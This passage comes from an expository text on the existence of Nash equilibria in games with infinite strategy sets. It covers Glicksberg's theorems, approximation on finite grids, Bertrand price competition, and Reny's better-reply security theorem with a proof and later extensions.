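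The same argument shows that an equilibrium exists if a player is restricted to a nonempty, convex and weak* closed set of mixed strategies. Suppose player 1's distribution in the pursuit game must have a mean of at most 1/4. In equilibrium player 1 chooses 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4, player 2 chooses 1/4, and the expected payment is 3/16. Player 1 would earn 9/16 by choosing 1 with certainty, but the restriction forbids it. So in a game like this, one should check deviations to the permitted mixed strategies rather than to pure strategies.

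### How complicated an equilibrium can be

The equilibrium that Glicksberg's theorem guarantees may require players to mix over infinitely many points. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2007) describes a zero-sum game, constructed by Oliver Gross, whose payoff is a ratio of polynomials. In its only equilibrium, both players use the Cantor distribution, which gives every point probability zero and is concentrated on a set of total length zero.

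Polynomial payoffs rule this out. In the pursuit game, player 1's distribution affects payoffs only through E[x] and E[x²]. The possible pairs form the convex hull of the curve (x, x²). By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of a convex hull in the plane is a weighted average of at most three points of the original set. We can therefore replace any mixed strategy with one on at most three points without changing anyone's payoff.

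Stein and colleagues extend this argument to all separable games, in which each payoff is a finite sum of products and each factor is a continuous function of one player's strategy. They also sharpen the bound by ignoring moments that do not affect the other players' payoffs. For one pair of polynomial payoffs on [−1, 1], the bound based on degree alone is five points for each player, while the sharper bound is two for player 1 and four for player 2. In the equilibrium they computed, player 1 chooses the point −1 with probability 0.5532 and the point 0.1149 otherwise, and player 2 always chooses 0.7166.

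### Three results called Glicksberg's theorem

"Glicksberg's theorem" can refer to the fixed-point theorem, the existence theorem for mixed equilibria or a minimax theorem. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which a zero-sum game with compact strategy sets has equal lower and upper values in mixed strategies. When payoffs are continuous, it follows from the existence theorem, because a zero-sum game with an equilibrium has a value. According to Khan and colleagues, Jean Ville had already proved the continuous case in 1938 for strategies in the unit interval.

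The minimax theorem also holds for some discontinuous payoffs. A RAND Corporation paper, *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs*, proves it on compact metric spaces when the payoff is upper semicontinuous or lower semicontinuous in the whole strategy profile. Mertens (1983), in *The Minmax Theorem for U.S.C.-L.S.C. Payoff Functions*, instead assumes that each player's payoff is upper semicontinuous in that player's own strategy and bounded above or below. Under these conditions, each player can also get within any ε > 0 of the value by mixing over finitely many points.

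Mertens reports an example by Harold Kuhn in which finite mixtures fail because one strategy set is not compact. Player 1 picks a number x in [0, 1]. Player 2 picks a continuous function φ from [0, 1] to itself with integral 1/2, and pays φ(x). Player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by choosing x uniformly at random, and player 2 can hold the payment to 1/2 with the constant function 1/2. But if player 1 mixes over finitely many points, player 2 can choose a function that is zero at all of them and pay nothing. Restricting player 1 to a finite grid, however fine, therefore lowers the value from 1/2 to 0. The payoff is jointly continuous, but player 2's functions can be arbitrarily steep.

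### Existence by finite grids

The existence theorem also follows from Nash's theorem for finite games, without a fixed-point theorem in infinite dimensions. Each Xᵢ is compact, so for each k it contains a finite grid such that every strategy lies within 1/k of a grid point. The game on these grids has a mixed equilibrium σᵏ. Since each Δᵢ is weak* compact, some subsequence of these equilibria converges to a profile σ.

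To show that σ is an equilibrium of the original game, take any pure strategy yᵢ and choose grid points yᵢᵏ that converge to it. Because σᵏ is an equilibrium on the grid,

uᵢ(yᵢᵏ, σ₋ᵢᵏ) ≤ uᵢ(σᵏ).

Expected payoffs are continuous, so both sides converge along the subsequence, which gives uᵢ(yᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

For example, suppose both players in the pursuit game must choose from 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Player 2 can no longer choose 1/2, but the game has an equilibrium in which player 2 mixes equally on 1/3 and 2/3 and player 1 mixes equally on 0 and 1. The expected payment is 1/4 + 1/36 = 5/18. If there are m + 1 equally spaced points and m is odd, player 2 mixes on the two points nearest 1/2 and the expected payment is 1/4 + 1/(4m²). As m grows, those two points converge to 1/2 and the expected payment converges to 1/4.

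Every limit of grid equilibria is an equilibrium when payoffs are continuous, but some equilibria are not limits of grid equilibria. *Nash Equilibria as Limits of Equilibria of Nearby Finite Games* (Dilmé, 2026) gives an example in which two players each choose from −1, 0 and the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A player who chooses a positive number a receives a² if the opponent chooses 1, loses 2a if the opponent chooses a/2, and otherwise gets 0. Choosing −1 or 0 always yields 0. In one equilibrium, both players choose −1 and 0 with probability 1/4 each and every positive number a with probability a/4. Every action then has an expected payoff of 0, since a² × 1/4 − 2a × a/8 = 0 for every positive a.

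No sequence of equilibria on finer and finer grids converges to this one. In any grid equilibrium close enough to it, both players would choose −1 and 1 with positive probability. Since −1 earns 0, no available action could earn more than 0. Consider a player whose smallest available positive number, a, is no larger than the opponent's. The opponent cannot choose a/2, so choosing a never loses anything and earns a² whenever the opponent chooses 1. Its expected payoff is therefore positive, a contradiction. Dilmé also proves that if the payoffs of the finite games may differ from the original ones by amounts that shrink to zero, every equilibrium of a game with compact metric strategy sets and bounded measurable payoffs is a limit of equilibria of finite games.

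### The error bound for Lipschitz payoffs

**Grid bound.** Suppose each player's payoff is Lipschitz in the player's own strategy with constant L, and each of the player's strategies lies within δ of the player's grid. Then every equilibrium of the grid game is an Lδ-equilibrium of the original game.

To prove this, let σ be an equilibrium of the grid game, y any strategy of player i and z the nearest grid point to y. Then

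uᵢ(y, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(z, σ₋ᵢ) + Lδ ≤ uᵢ(σ) + Lδ.

The first inequality holds because averaging over the others' strategies preserves the Lipschitz constant, and the second holds because z is available on the grid. The bound does not restrict how strongly one player's choice affects another's payoff. That restriction is a separate condition, which matters in games with many players.

In the pursuit game L = 2, because

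|(x − y)² − (z − y)²| = |x − z| · |x + z − 2y| ≤ 2|x − z|.

With 101 equally spaced points from 0 to 1, δ is 0.005 and the bound is again 0.01.

The actual error is much smaller on this grid. In every equilibrium of the grid game, player 2 chooses 1/2, and player 1 chooses 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, for some p between 0.495 and 0.505. Player 1's mean is p, and no grid point is closer to it than 1/2. In the original game, player 2 would gain at most 0.005² = 0.000025 by moving to p.

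A grid that leaves out the ends of the interval gives a larger error. Suppose the grid is the 100 points 0.005, 0.015, …, 0.995, so that δ is again 0.005. In one equilibrium, player 1 mixes equally on 0.005 and 0.995, and player 2 mixes equally on 0.495 and 0.505. Player 1 can then gain 0.004975 by moving to 0 or 1, which is almost half the bound. Player 1's payoff has a nonzero slope at the ends, so player 1's error is roughly proportional to the grid spacing, whereas player 2's depends on the square of the spacing.

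The grid grows quickly with dimension. If strategies are points in a three-dimensional unit cube and L = 2 in the maximum norm, a 0.01 guarantee from this bound requires 100³ = 1,000,000 points per player. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso (2020), in *Computing Nash equilibria for integer programming games*, avoid building the whole grid in advance. Their method finds an equilibrium of a small finite game and checks whether any player can gain more than ε by using a strategy outside it. If so, the method adds that strategy and repeats. By the same inequalities, each new strategy is more than ε/L from all of that player's earlier ones. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points this far apart, so the method stops.

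In the pursuit game, suppose both players start with only the strategy 0. The method adds 1 for player 1, then 1 for player 2. The players now mix equally on 0 and 1, so player 2 can reduce the expected payment from 1/2 to 1/4 by choosing 1/2. Once the method adds 1/2 for player 2, the finite game contains the exact equilibrium of the pursuit game.

### Continuity without a rate

Continuity guarantees that grid equilibria become accurate as the grid gets finer, but it does not by itself determine how fine the grid must be. Suppose a single player chooses x in [0, 1] and receives max(0, 1 − 1000|x − 0.505|). This payoff is zero at all 101 points of the grid with spacing 0.01, so every grid point is an equilibrium of the grid game. But in the original game the player can gain 1 by choosing 0.505. For any finer grid, a similar payoff with a narrow enough spike between two grid points has the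 same problem.

Some payoffs that are not Lipschitz still have a known limit on how much they can change over a given distance. Suppose player 2 pays √|x − y| instead of (x − y)². This function is infinitely steep where x = y, but moving a distance δ changes it by at most √δ. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 then requires δ = 0.0001, or 5,001 equally spaced points. Stein and colleagues note that such a bound, called a Hölder condition, can replace the Lipschitz condition in their algorithm. They add that some quantitative limit on how fast payoffs vary seems necessary to bound the algorithm's running time.

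### A payoff that drops at the ends

In a modified pursuit game, player 1 receives 0 after choosing 0 or 1, and (x − y)² otherwise. The payoff is lower semicontinuous, so the minimax theorem still applies, and the value is still 1/4. Player 1 can guarantee (1/2 − η)² for any small η > 0 by mixing equally between η and 1 − η. But every strategy of player 1 earns less than 1/4 against y = 1/2, so the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

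The fixed-point proof fails because player 1 has no best reply to any distribution player 2 chooses. If that distribution has mean m and variance s², player 1's expected payoff from any x strictly between 0 and 1 is s² + (x − m)². This payoff increases towards at least one end of the interval but drops to 0 at the end itself, so player 1 never attains the supremum.

The grid proof fails at the limit. On the grid with spacing 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 mixes equally on 0.01 and 0.99, player 2 plays y = 1/2, and the payment is 0.49² = 0.2401. As the spacing shrinks, the payment in such equilibria approaches 1/4, but player 1's strategies converge weak* to the equal mixture of 0 and 1, which earns 0. The inequality uᵢ(yᵢᵏ, σ₋ᵢᵏ) ≤ uᵢ(σᵏ) holds on every grid, but uᵢ(σᵏ) no longer converges to uᵢ(σ). Khan and colleagues object to ordinary probabilities in infinite games because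 distinctions that affect payoffs on every finite grid, such as that between 0 and the next grid point, can disappear in the limit.

The grid equilibria are still useful here as approximations. With spacing 0.01, player 1 can gain less than 0.0099 by deviating in the continuous game, and player 2 cannot gain at all. Grid equilibria are not useful approximations in every discontinuous game. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) points to auctions that have an approximate equilibrium on a grid but none when bids are continuous.

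## Price competition and Reny's theorem

Two sellers offer the same product, have no costs, and each choose a price in [0, 1]. Buyers want 1 − p units at price p. They all go to the cheaper seller, or half go to each if the prices are equal. Let π(p) = p(1 − p) be the profit from serving the whole market at price p. Seller i earns

- π(pᵢ) if pᵢ < pⱼ,
- π(pᵢ)/2 if pᵢ = pⱼ,
- 0 if pᵢ > pⱼ.

Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who discussed it in 1883.

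If both sellers charge 0, neither earns anything, and neither can gain by raising the price alone, because every customer would buy from the other. So (0, 0) is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. If both charge the same price between 0 and 1, either seller gains by charging slightly less. At (1, 1) nobody buys, and either seller gains by charging 1/2. If the prices differ and the lower one is positive, the more expensive seller earns nothing and could earn something by undercutting. If the lower price is 0, the seller who charges it would do better at half the rival's price. In the quantity game with the same demand, the price was 1/3 and each firm earned 1/9.

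### Jumps in both directions

At (0.4, 0.4) each seller earns 0.12. If seller 1's price stays at 0.4, seller 1 earns 0.24 when seller 2's price is even slightly higher, so seller 1's payoff is not upper semicontinuous at this point. Seller 1 earns 0 when seller 2's price is even slightly lower, so the payoff is not lower semicontinuous there either.

The existence theorem for continuous payoffs therefore does not apply, and neither does Dasgupta and Maskin's version, which requires upper semicontinuous payoffs. Reny's survey extends Sion's theorem to several players, but this extension requires each player's payoff to be lower semicontinuous in the other players' strategies.

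The proofs of the earlier theorems do not apply here because some prices have no best reply. Against a price p₂ in (0, 1/2], seller 1 can get arbitrarily close to π(p₂) by charging slightly less than p₂, but no price earns exactly π(p₂). The set B(p) of profiles of best replies is therefore empty whenever either price lies in (0, 1/2], whereas Kakutani's theorem requires B(p) to be nonempty for every p.

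The game does meet the other conditions, since the set of prices is compact and convex and each seller's payoff is quasiconcave in its own price. Against p₂ = 0.4, for example, seller 1 earns at least 0.1 at prices from about 0.113 up to and including 0.4, and at least 0.2 at prices from about 0.276 up to but not including 0.4. Both sets of prices are intervals, as quasiconcavity requires.

### Securing a payoff

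Player i can **secure** the payoff a at a profile x if some strategy ŷᵢ satisfies

uᵢ(ŷᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ a for every z₋ᵢ close enough to x₋ᵢ.

At (0.4, 0.4), a price of 0.39 secures 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.2379, because it is the lower price as long as the rival charges more than 0.39. A price of 0.4 secures only 0, since the rival may charge slightly less. Prices just below 0.4 secure payoffs as close to 0.24 as desired, but no price secures 0.24.

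Let sᵢ(x₋ᵢ) be the supremum of the payoffs that player i can secure at x. It depends only on the others' strategies and never exceeds the value function vᵢ(x₋ᵢ). It can be smaller because a securing strategy must also work against small changes in the others' strategies, whereas the replies that define vᵢ(x₋ᵢ) need only work against x₋ᵢ itself.

*On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny 1999) calls a game **payoff secure** if, for every profile x and every ε > 0, each player i can secure uᵢ(x) − ε at x. Equivalently, sᵢ = vᵢ everywhere. If a player's payoff is lower semicontinuous in the others' strategies, the player can secure this amount by keeping xᵢ. The pricing game is payoff secure even though this semicontinuity fails. A seller who earns nothing can secure 0 with any price, and a seller who earns a positive amount can secure almost as much by cutting the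 price slightly.

Sion's game is not payoff secure. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 at (0, 1/2) but can secure only 0 there. The strategy 0 does not guarantee more than 0 if x₂ rises slightly, and every other strategy yields 0 against x₂ = 1/2.

### Reciprocal upper semicontinuity

A vector α = (α₁, …, αₙ) is a limit payoff vector at x if some sequence of profiles converges to x and the players' payoffs along it converge to α. The actual payoff vector u(x) is always one of these, because the sequence can be constant.

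A game is **reciprocally upper semicontinuous** if, whenever α is a limit payoff vector at x and uᵢ(x) < αᵢ for some player i, there is a player j with uⱼ(x) > αⱼ. That is, if one player's payoff jumps down at the limit, another's jumps up. Simon (1987) introduced the condition in *Games with Discontinuous Payoffs* under the name "complementary discontinuities". With a single player, nobody else's payoff can jump up, so the condition reduces to upper semicontinuity.

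The pricing game satisfies the condition because the sellers' payoffs always add up to π(min(p₁, p₂)), which is continuous, so if one seller's payoff jumps down, the other's jumps up by the same amount. Suppose prices converge to (0.4, 0.4) with seller 1's price always below seller 2's. At the limit, seller 1's payoff falls from 0.24 to 0.12 and seller 2's rises from 0 to 0.12.

Dasgupta and Maskin had assumed that the sum of payoffs is upper semicontinuous. This assumption implies Simon's condition, but it depends on the units used for each player's payoff. Measuring seller 1's profit in a currency worth half as much doubles the numbers without changing any incentives. The sum at (0.4, 0.4) is then 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36, but it approaches 0.48 as seller 1's price rises to 0.4 from below, so the sum is no longer upper semicontinuous. Simon's condition still holds because it concerns only the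 direction of each jump.

It also allows jumps that reduce the total payoff. Suppose half of the buyers leave the market when the prices are equal, so that each seller earns 0.06 at (0.4, 0.4). Seller 1's payoff then drops by 0.18 at the limit. Seller 2's payoff rises by only 0.06, but that is enough to satisfy the condition.

### Better-reply security

A game is **better-reply secure** if, for every profile x that is not an equilibrium and every limit payoff vector α at x, some player i can secure a payoff strictly greater than αᵢ at x, that is, sᵢ(x₋ᵢ) > αᵢ.

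At (0.4, 0.4) there are three limit payoff vectors.

| Prices along the sequence | Limit payoffs | Who can secure more by charging 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 slightly cheaper | (0.24, 0) | Seller 2 |
| Seller 2 slightly cheaper | (0, 0.24) | Seller 1 |
| Equal | (0.12, 0.12) | Both |

The player who can secure more may depend on α, and in this game must, because neither seller can secure more than 0.24. A 2013 working paper by Reny makes the same point about nearby profiles, where which seller gains from a price cut depends on whose price is higher. At (0.395, 0.4), for example, seller 1 would lose about 0.001 by moving to 0.39, while seller 2's payoff would rise from 0 to 0.2379 with the same move.

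The other profiles are similar. If the prices are equal and strictly between 0 and 1, at least one seller's limit payoff is no more than π(p)/2, and both sellers can secure more than that. At (1, 1) the only limit payoff vector is (0, 0), and each seller can secure 1/4. When the prices differ, payoffs are continuous, so the only limit payoff vector is the actual payoff vector. If the lower price is positive, the seller with the higher price earns 0 and can secure a positive payoff by undercutting. If the lower price is 0, the seller charging it can secure a positive payoff by charging half the rival's price instead. So the pricing game is better-reply secure.

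Sion's game is not better-reply secure because the condition fails at every profile (x₁, 1/2). None of these profiles is an equilibrium, and (0, 0) is a limit payoff vector at each of them, but neither player can secure more than 0 there. Changing u₁(0, 1/2) from 1 to 0 makes all these profiles equilibria, so the condition no longer applies to them. At every other profile, player 1 can secure 1 and player 2 can secure 0. The only possible limit payoff vectors are (1, −1) and (0, 0), so player 2 can secure more than the first gives them, and player 1 can secure more than the second gives them. The altered game is therefore better-reply secure.

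### Two conditions that imply better-reply security

**Proposition.** A game that is payoff secure and reciprocally upper semicontinuous is better-reply secure.

To prove this, let x be a profile that is not an equilibrium and α a limit payoff vector at x.

Suppose first that α = u(x). Some player i has a strategy yᵢ with uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(x). By payoff security, player i can secure a payoff arbitrarily close to uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) at (yᵢ, x₋ᵢ). The payoffs a player can secure depend only on the others' strategies, so player i can secure the same payoff at x. If it is close enough to uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ), it exceeds αᵢ = uᵢ(x).

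Now suppose that α ≠ u(x). Then uⱼ(x) > αⱼ for some player j. This is immediate if α is below u(x) in some coordinate. If it is not, then α is above u(x) in some coordinate, and reciprocal upper semicontinuity provides such a player j. By payoff security, player j can secure a payoff close enough to uⱼ(x) to exceed αⱼ. ∎

The converse is false. Suppose all the buyers leave the market when the prices are equal, so both sellers earn 0 at (0.4, 0.4). Along a sequence of prices that converges to (0.4, 0.4) with seller 1 slightly cheaper, seller 1's payoff approaches 0.24 but drops to 0 at the limit, while seller 2's payoff is 0 throughout. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity therefore fails. But seller 2 can still secure 0.2379, and the game remains better-reply secure.

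### Reny's theorem

**Theorem (Reny, 1999).** Suppose a game has finitely many players, each strategy set is a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a Euclidean space, and each payoff is bounded and quasiconcave in the player's own strategy. If the game is better-reply secure, it has a pure Nash equilibrium.

The theorem for continuous quasiconcave payoffs is a special case of Reny's theorem. When payoffs are continuous, u(x) is the only limit payoff vector at x, and a player with a profitable deviation from x can secure nearly all of the payoff that the deviation yields.

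Reny's theorem also requires quasiconcave payoffs and compact strategy sets. The pursuit game has continuous payoffs, so it is better-reply secure, but it has no pure equilibrium because player 1's payoff is not quasiconcave. If the two sellers must choose prices in (0, 1], which is not compact, the pricing game still passes every check above but loses its only equilibrium.

McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky call Reny's original argument "quite ingenious and involved" in *Games with Discontinuous Payoffs* (2009). The shorter proof below starts from their reformulation of better-reply security and follows the method in Reny's survey. It uses strategies better than the current ones because best replies may not exist.

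*One set of targets near each profile.* Let x be a profile that is not an equilibrium. Better-reply security allows a different player to gain for each limit payoff vector. The first step replaces all these vectors with a single target payoff aᵢ for each player. There are a closed ball C around x, strategies ŷᵢ and targets aᵢ such that:

- **Guarantee:** uᵢ(ŷᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ aᵢ for every player i and every profile z in C.
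- **Shortfall:** at every profile z in C, some player i has uᵢ(z) < aᵢ.

To find them, write sᵢ for sᵢ(x₋ᵢ). For some ε > 0, every profile z within ε of x gives some player i less than sᵢ − ε. Otherwise, for each k there would be a profile zᵏ within 1/k of x with uᵢ(zᵏ) ≥ sᵢ − 1/k for every player i. Since payoffs are bounded, the vectors u(zᵏ) would converge along a subsequence to a vector α with αᵢ ≥ sᵢ for every i. Then α would be a limit payoff vector at x, and no player i could secure more than αᵢ, which contradicts better-reply security.

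Let aᵢ = sᵢ − ε. Since aᵢ is below sᵢ, player i has a strategy ŷᵢ that yields at least aᵢ whenever the other players' strategies are close enough to x₋ᵢ. A small enough ball C therefore has both properties.

In the pricing game at (0.4, 0.4), we can take C to be the set of profiles in which both prices are within 0.005 of 0.4. We can then take ŷ₁ = ŷ₂ = 0.39 and a₁ = a₂ = 0.2379. The guarantee holds because the rival charges at least 0.395, so a seller who charges 0.39 undercuts the rival and earns 0.2379. The shortfall holds because the sellers' total profit in C is at most π(0.405), or about 0.241, so one of them earns at most about 0.1205, which is less than 0.2379.

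*A finite cover.* Suppose the game has no equilibrium. Then every profile is the centre of such a ball. The set X of all profiles is compact, so the interiors of finitely many of these balls, C¹, …, Cᵐ, cover X. Let ŷᵢᵏ and aᵢᵏ be player i's strategy and target for the ball Cᵏ.

*Choosing a strategy where balls overlap.* A profile may lie in several balls, which give the same player different targets. Suppose a player earns 0.15 at a profile that lies in two balls, with targets of 0.1 and 0.2. The strategy that guarantees 0.2 is an improvement, but the one that guarantees 0.1 may not be, so the player should use only the first. Player i may therefore use ŷᵢᵏ at z if z lies in Cᵏ but not in the interior of any ball Cʲ with aᵢʲ > aᵢᵏ. This rule keeps the graph closed.

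Let Fᵢ(z) be the set of all weighted averages of the strategies that player i may use at z. It has the properties that Kakutani's theorem requires:

- Fᵢ(z) is nonempty. At least one ball contains z in its interior, and among all such balls, player i may use the strategy from one with the highest target.
- Fᵢ(z) is convex, because it contains all weighted averages of its elements.
- Fᵢ has a closed graph. For each k, the profiles at which player i may use ŷᵢᵏ form a closed set, since the rule starts with a closed ball and removes open sets. Now suppose that zʳ → z and wʳ → w, with wʳ in Fᵢ(zʳ) for every r. There are only finitely many strategies ŷᵢᵏ, so along some subsequence every wʳ is an average of the same ones, with weights that converge. Player i may use all of these strategies at z too, so w belongs to Fᵢ(z).

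*The contradiction.* By Kakutani's theorem, there is a profile z such that zᵢ belongs to Fᵢ(z) for every player i. Let Cʲ be a ball whose interior contains z. By the shortfall property, some player i has uᵢ(z) < aᵢʲ. Every strategy ŷᵢᵏ that this player may use at z has aᵢᵏ ≥ aᵢʲ, since the rule would otherwise exclude it. The guarantee then gives

uᵢ(ŷᵢᵏ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ aᵢᵏ ≥ aᵢʲ.

So all these strategies yield at least aᵢʲ against z₋ᵢ. By quasiconcavity, their weighted averages do too. But zᵢ is such an average, so uᵢ(z) ≥ aᵢʲ, a contradiction. The game therefore has an equilibrium. ∎

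The proof extends to infinite-dimensional strategy sets without the Glicksberg–Fan theorem. Each Fᵢ(z) lies in the convex hull of finitely many strategies, so Kakutani's theorem for Euclidean spaces is enough. This extension is needed to apply Reny's theorem to mixed strategies, which form an infinite-dimensional set when a player has infinitely many pure strategies.

### Sellers with different costs

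The pricing game no longer has a pure equilibrium if seller 2 pays 0.2 for each unit sold and seller 1 still has no costs. Seller 1 has no best reply to any p₂ in (0, 1/2]. If p₂ is higher, seller 1 charges 1/2, and seller 2 can then profit by undercutting. If p₂ = 0, seller 2 sells at a loss and would rather charge 1.

Strategy sets are still compact and convex, and payoffs are still quasiconcave. The game is also payoff secure, because a price cut secures nearly all of any positive profit and a price of 1 secures 0. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity fails at (0.2, 0.2). If seller 1's price approaches 0.2 from below while seller 2 charges 0.2, payoffs approach (0.16, 0), but at the limit they are (0.08, 0). Seller 1's payoff jumps down, and seller 2's does not jump up because seller 2 makes no profit on the half of the customers it gains. Better-reply security also fails, because seller 1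 cannot secure more than 0.16 and seller 2 cannot secure more than 0. If all buyers chose seller 1 when the prices were equal, (0.2, 0.2) would be an equilibrium.

The game does have approximate equilibria. At (0.19, 0.2), seller 1 earns 0.1539 and could gain less than 0.0061 by moving closer to 0.2, while seller 2 cannot gain at all. Reny's survey states more generally that a game has a pure ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 if it meets the theorem's conditions on strategy sets and payoffs, is payoff secure, and has continuous value functions. The survey also cites an example by the economist Guilherme Carmona showing that the condition on value functions cannot be dropped.

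In a better-reply secure game, limits of approximate equilibria are exact equilibria. Suppose each zᵏ is an εₖ-equilibrium, where εₖ → 0, zᵏ → x and u(zᵏ) → α. If x were not an equilibrium, some player i could secure αᵢ + δ at x for some δ > 0. For large k, switching to the securing strategy would then raise player i's payoff at zᵏ by at least δ/2, which is impossible once εₖ < δ/2. When the firms' costs differ, the approximate equilibria converge to (0.2, 0.2), where better-reply security fails. Prokopovych's *A Short Proof of Reny's Existence Theorem for Payoff Secure Games* proves the theorem for payoff secure games by first showing that approximate equilibria exist.

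Taking every εₖ to be 0 shows that the equilibria of a better-reply secure game form a closed set. Better-reply security is not necessary for an equilibrium to exist. For example, suppose a single player chooses x in [0, 1] and receives 1 if x > 0 and 0 if x = 0. The set of equilibria is (0, 1], which is not closed, so the game is not better-reply secure.

Limits of equilibria on finite grids need not be equilibria, even in a better-reply secure game. The limit is an equilibrium when sellers with no costs compete on price. If prices must be multiples of 0.01, the pure equilibria are (0, 0) and (0.01, 0.01), and such equilibria converge to (0, 0) as the grid becomes finer. But suppose a single player receives 1 for choosing exactly 1/3 and 0 otherwise. This game is better-reply secure, but a decimal grid omits 1/3 however fine it is, so every grid point is an equilibrium of the grid game.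 As Khan and colleagues explain, Simon allowed for such cases by requiring only that some sequence of grids lead to an equilibrium, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions covered every sequence.

### Checking the condition

Better-reply security is often easy to check because it does not require finding best replies. One good strategy for each player near each profile is enough, and in many economic games the same kind of strategy works everywhere. In the pricing game, that strategy is a small price cut. The argument for two sellers extends to any number of sellers without costs who share the buyers equally when they tie for the lowest price, because a price cut still secures nearly all of any positive profit and total profit is still π evaluated at the lowest price. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity is also easy to check when payoffs jump only because customers, votes or prizes pass from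 one player to another. It is then enough to check that a player who receives more of them is better off. This condition fails when seller 2 charges a price equal to cost.

Khan and colleagues agree that the condition is easy to verify and widely applicable. They object that conditions like this exclude some discontinuities that matter in the games themselves, so that the approach "succeeds by assumption where it should succeed by argument". The game with different costs supports part of this objection, because it is a standard economic model that the theorem does not cover. But the game has no pure equilibrium, so no correct theorem could show that one exists without changing the game or the meaning of a strategy.

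### Dependence on payoff numbers

Whether a pure profile is an equilibrium depends only on how each player ranks the profiles, so replacing a player's payoffs with other numbers in the same order leaves the pure equilibria unchanged. A condition is ordinal if such replacements never affect whether it holds. Reny (2013) argues that conditions for the existence of pure equilibria should be ordinal, and notes that almost all of those in the literature, including better-reply security, are not.

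An example shows how better-reply security can depend on the numbers. Two players each choose a number in [0, 1]. Player 2 always receives 0. Player 1 receives

- 2 if x₁ = 1,
- 1 − x₂ if x₁ < 1 and x₂ > 0,
- 0 if x₁ < 1 and x₂ = 0.

The equilibria are the profiles with x₁ = 1. At any other profile player 1 can secure 2, and limit payoffs there never exceed 1, so the game is better-reply secure.

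Reducing the payoff of 2 to 1 preserves player 1's ranking of the profiles, because every other payoff is strictly below 1. A profile (x₁, 0) with x₁ < 1 is still not an equilibrium. But as x₂ approaches 0 from above, player 1's payoff approaches 1, which is now the most that player 1 can secure. Better-reply security therefore fails, although nothing relevant to the players' choices has changed.

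The example depends on player 1 having no payoff strictly between 1 and 2. When a player's payoffs fill an interval, as they do in the pricing game, some payoff always lies strictly between the limit and the larger payoff that the player can secure. Because of that intermediate payoff, the secured payoff stays strictly above the limit under any order-preserving change.

Reny's paper removes the dependence by comparing payoffs without taking limits. Under the revised condition, every profile that is not an equilibrium must have a neighbourhood U and a strategy ŷᵢ for each player i that together meet the following requirement. For every z in U, some player i gets strictly more than uᵢ(z) by playing ŷᵢ, whichever strategies in U the others play. Both versions of the example satisfy this condition. In the second version, the strategy 1 gives player 1 a payoff of 1 against every strategy of player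 2 near 0, and every profile near (x₁, 0) gives player 1 less than 1.

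## Matching a rival's location and weaker conditions

Two players each choose a point in [0, 1]. Player 1 receives 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise. Player 2 receives −(x₂ − 1/2)², whatever player 1 chooses. So player 2 chooses 1/2, player 1 does the same, and (1/2, 1/2) is the only equilibrium.

The strategy sets are compact and convex, and payoffs are quasiconcave because player 1's payoff against any x₂ is 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. However, the game is not better-reply secure, so Reny's theorem does not cover it. At a profile (x₁, 1/2) with x₁ ≠ 1/2, the only limit payoff vector is (0, 0). This profile is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would get 1 by moving to 1/2. But neither player can secure more than 0, because player 2 can never get more than 0 and no fixed choice by player 1 matches every x₂ near 1/2.

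Player 1 could still get a payoff of 1 against every nearby x₂ by choosing the same location. This does not secure the payoff, because securing it requires a single strategy that works against every nearby x₂. Later theorems relax that requirement.

### Finitely many securing strategies

McLennan and colleagues let a player divide the others' nearby strategies into finitely many closed sets and use a different reply on each. Player i can **multiply secure** the payoff a at x if there are strategies ŷᵢ¹, …, ŷᵢᴷ and closed sets F¹, …, Fᴷ, which together cover a neighbourhood of x₋ᵢ, such that

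uᵢ(ŷᵢᵏ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ a for every k and every z₋ᵢ in Fᵏ.

When payoffs are quasiconcave, a game is **multiply secure** if every profile x that is not an equilibrium has targets aᵢ, one for each player, such that every player i can multiply secure aᵢ at x and, at every profile z near x, some player i has uᵢ(z) < aᵢ. The proof of Reny's theorem showed that better-reply security gives such targets, with one strategy per player, so it implies multiple security.

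The converse is false. Suppose player 1 can match player 2 only roughly, and receives 1 in the following cases and 0 otherwise:

- x₁ = 1/4 and x₂ < 1/2,
- x₁ = 3/4 and x₂ > 1/2,
- 1/4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3/4 and x₂ = 1/2.

Player 2's payoff is the same as before. At (0, 1/2), player 1 cannot secure more than 0, because 1/4 does not yield more than 0 if x₂ rises slightly, 3/4 does not if x₂ falls slightly, and the points between them do not in either case. But 1/4 yields 1 against all of [0, 1/2], and 3/4 yields 1 against all of [1/2, 1]. Since these closed sets cover every x₂, player 1 can multiply secure 1, while player 1's payoff at every profile near (0, 1/2) is 0. The same argument works at every (x₁, 1/2) with x₁ outside [1/4, 3/4]. If x₂ ≠ 1/2, player 2 can secure more by moving to 1/2.

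Player 1 also has two winning replies in Sion's game, 0 when x₂ ≤ 1/2 and 1 when x₂ > 1/2. The set where x₂ > 1/2 is not closed, and we cannot close it by adding 1/2 because the reply 1 does not win against x₂ = 1/2.

The proof of Reny's theorem needs only one change to cover multiple security. Each ball now supplies several strategies for player i, and the player may use ŷᵢᵏ only where the others' strategies lie in Fᵏ. The sets Fᵏ are closed and finite in number, so the correspondence in the proof still has a closed graph. In the 2011 published version of their paper, McLennan and colleagues use their theorem to prove that stable configurations exist in games where people choose locations, similar to Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation.

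Finitely many strategies are still not enough in the exact matching game, because they match only finitely many of the infinitely many values of x₂ in every neighbourhood of 1/2.

### Replies that follow the others' strategies

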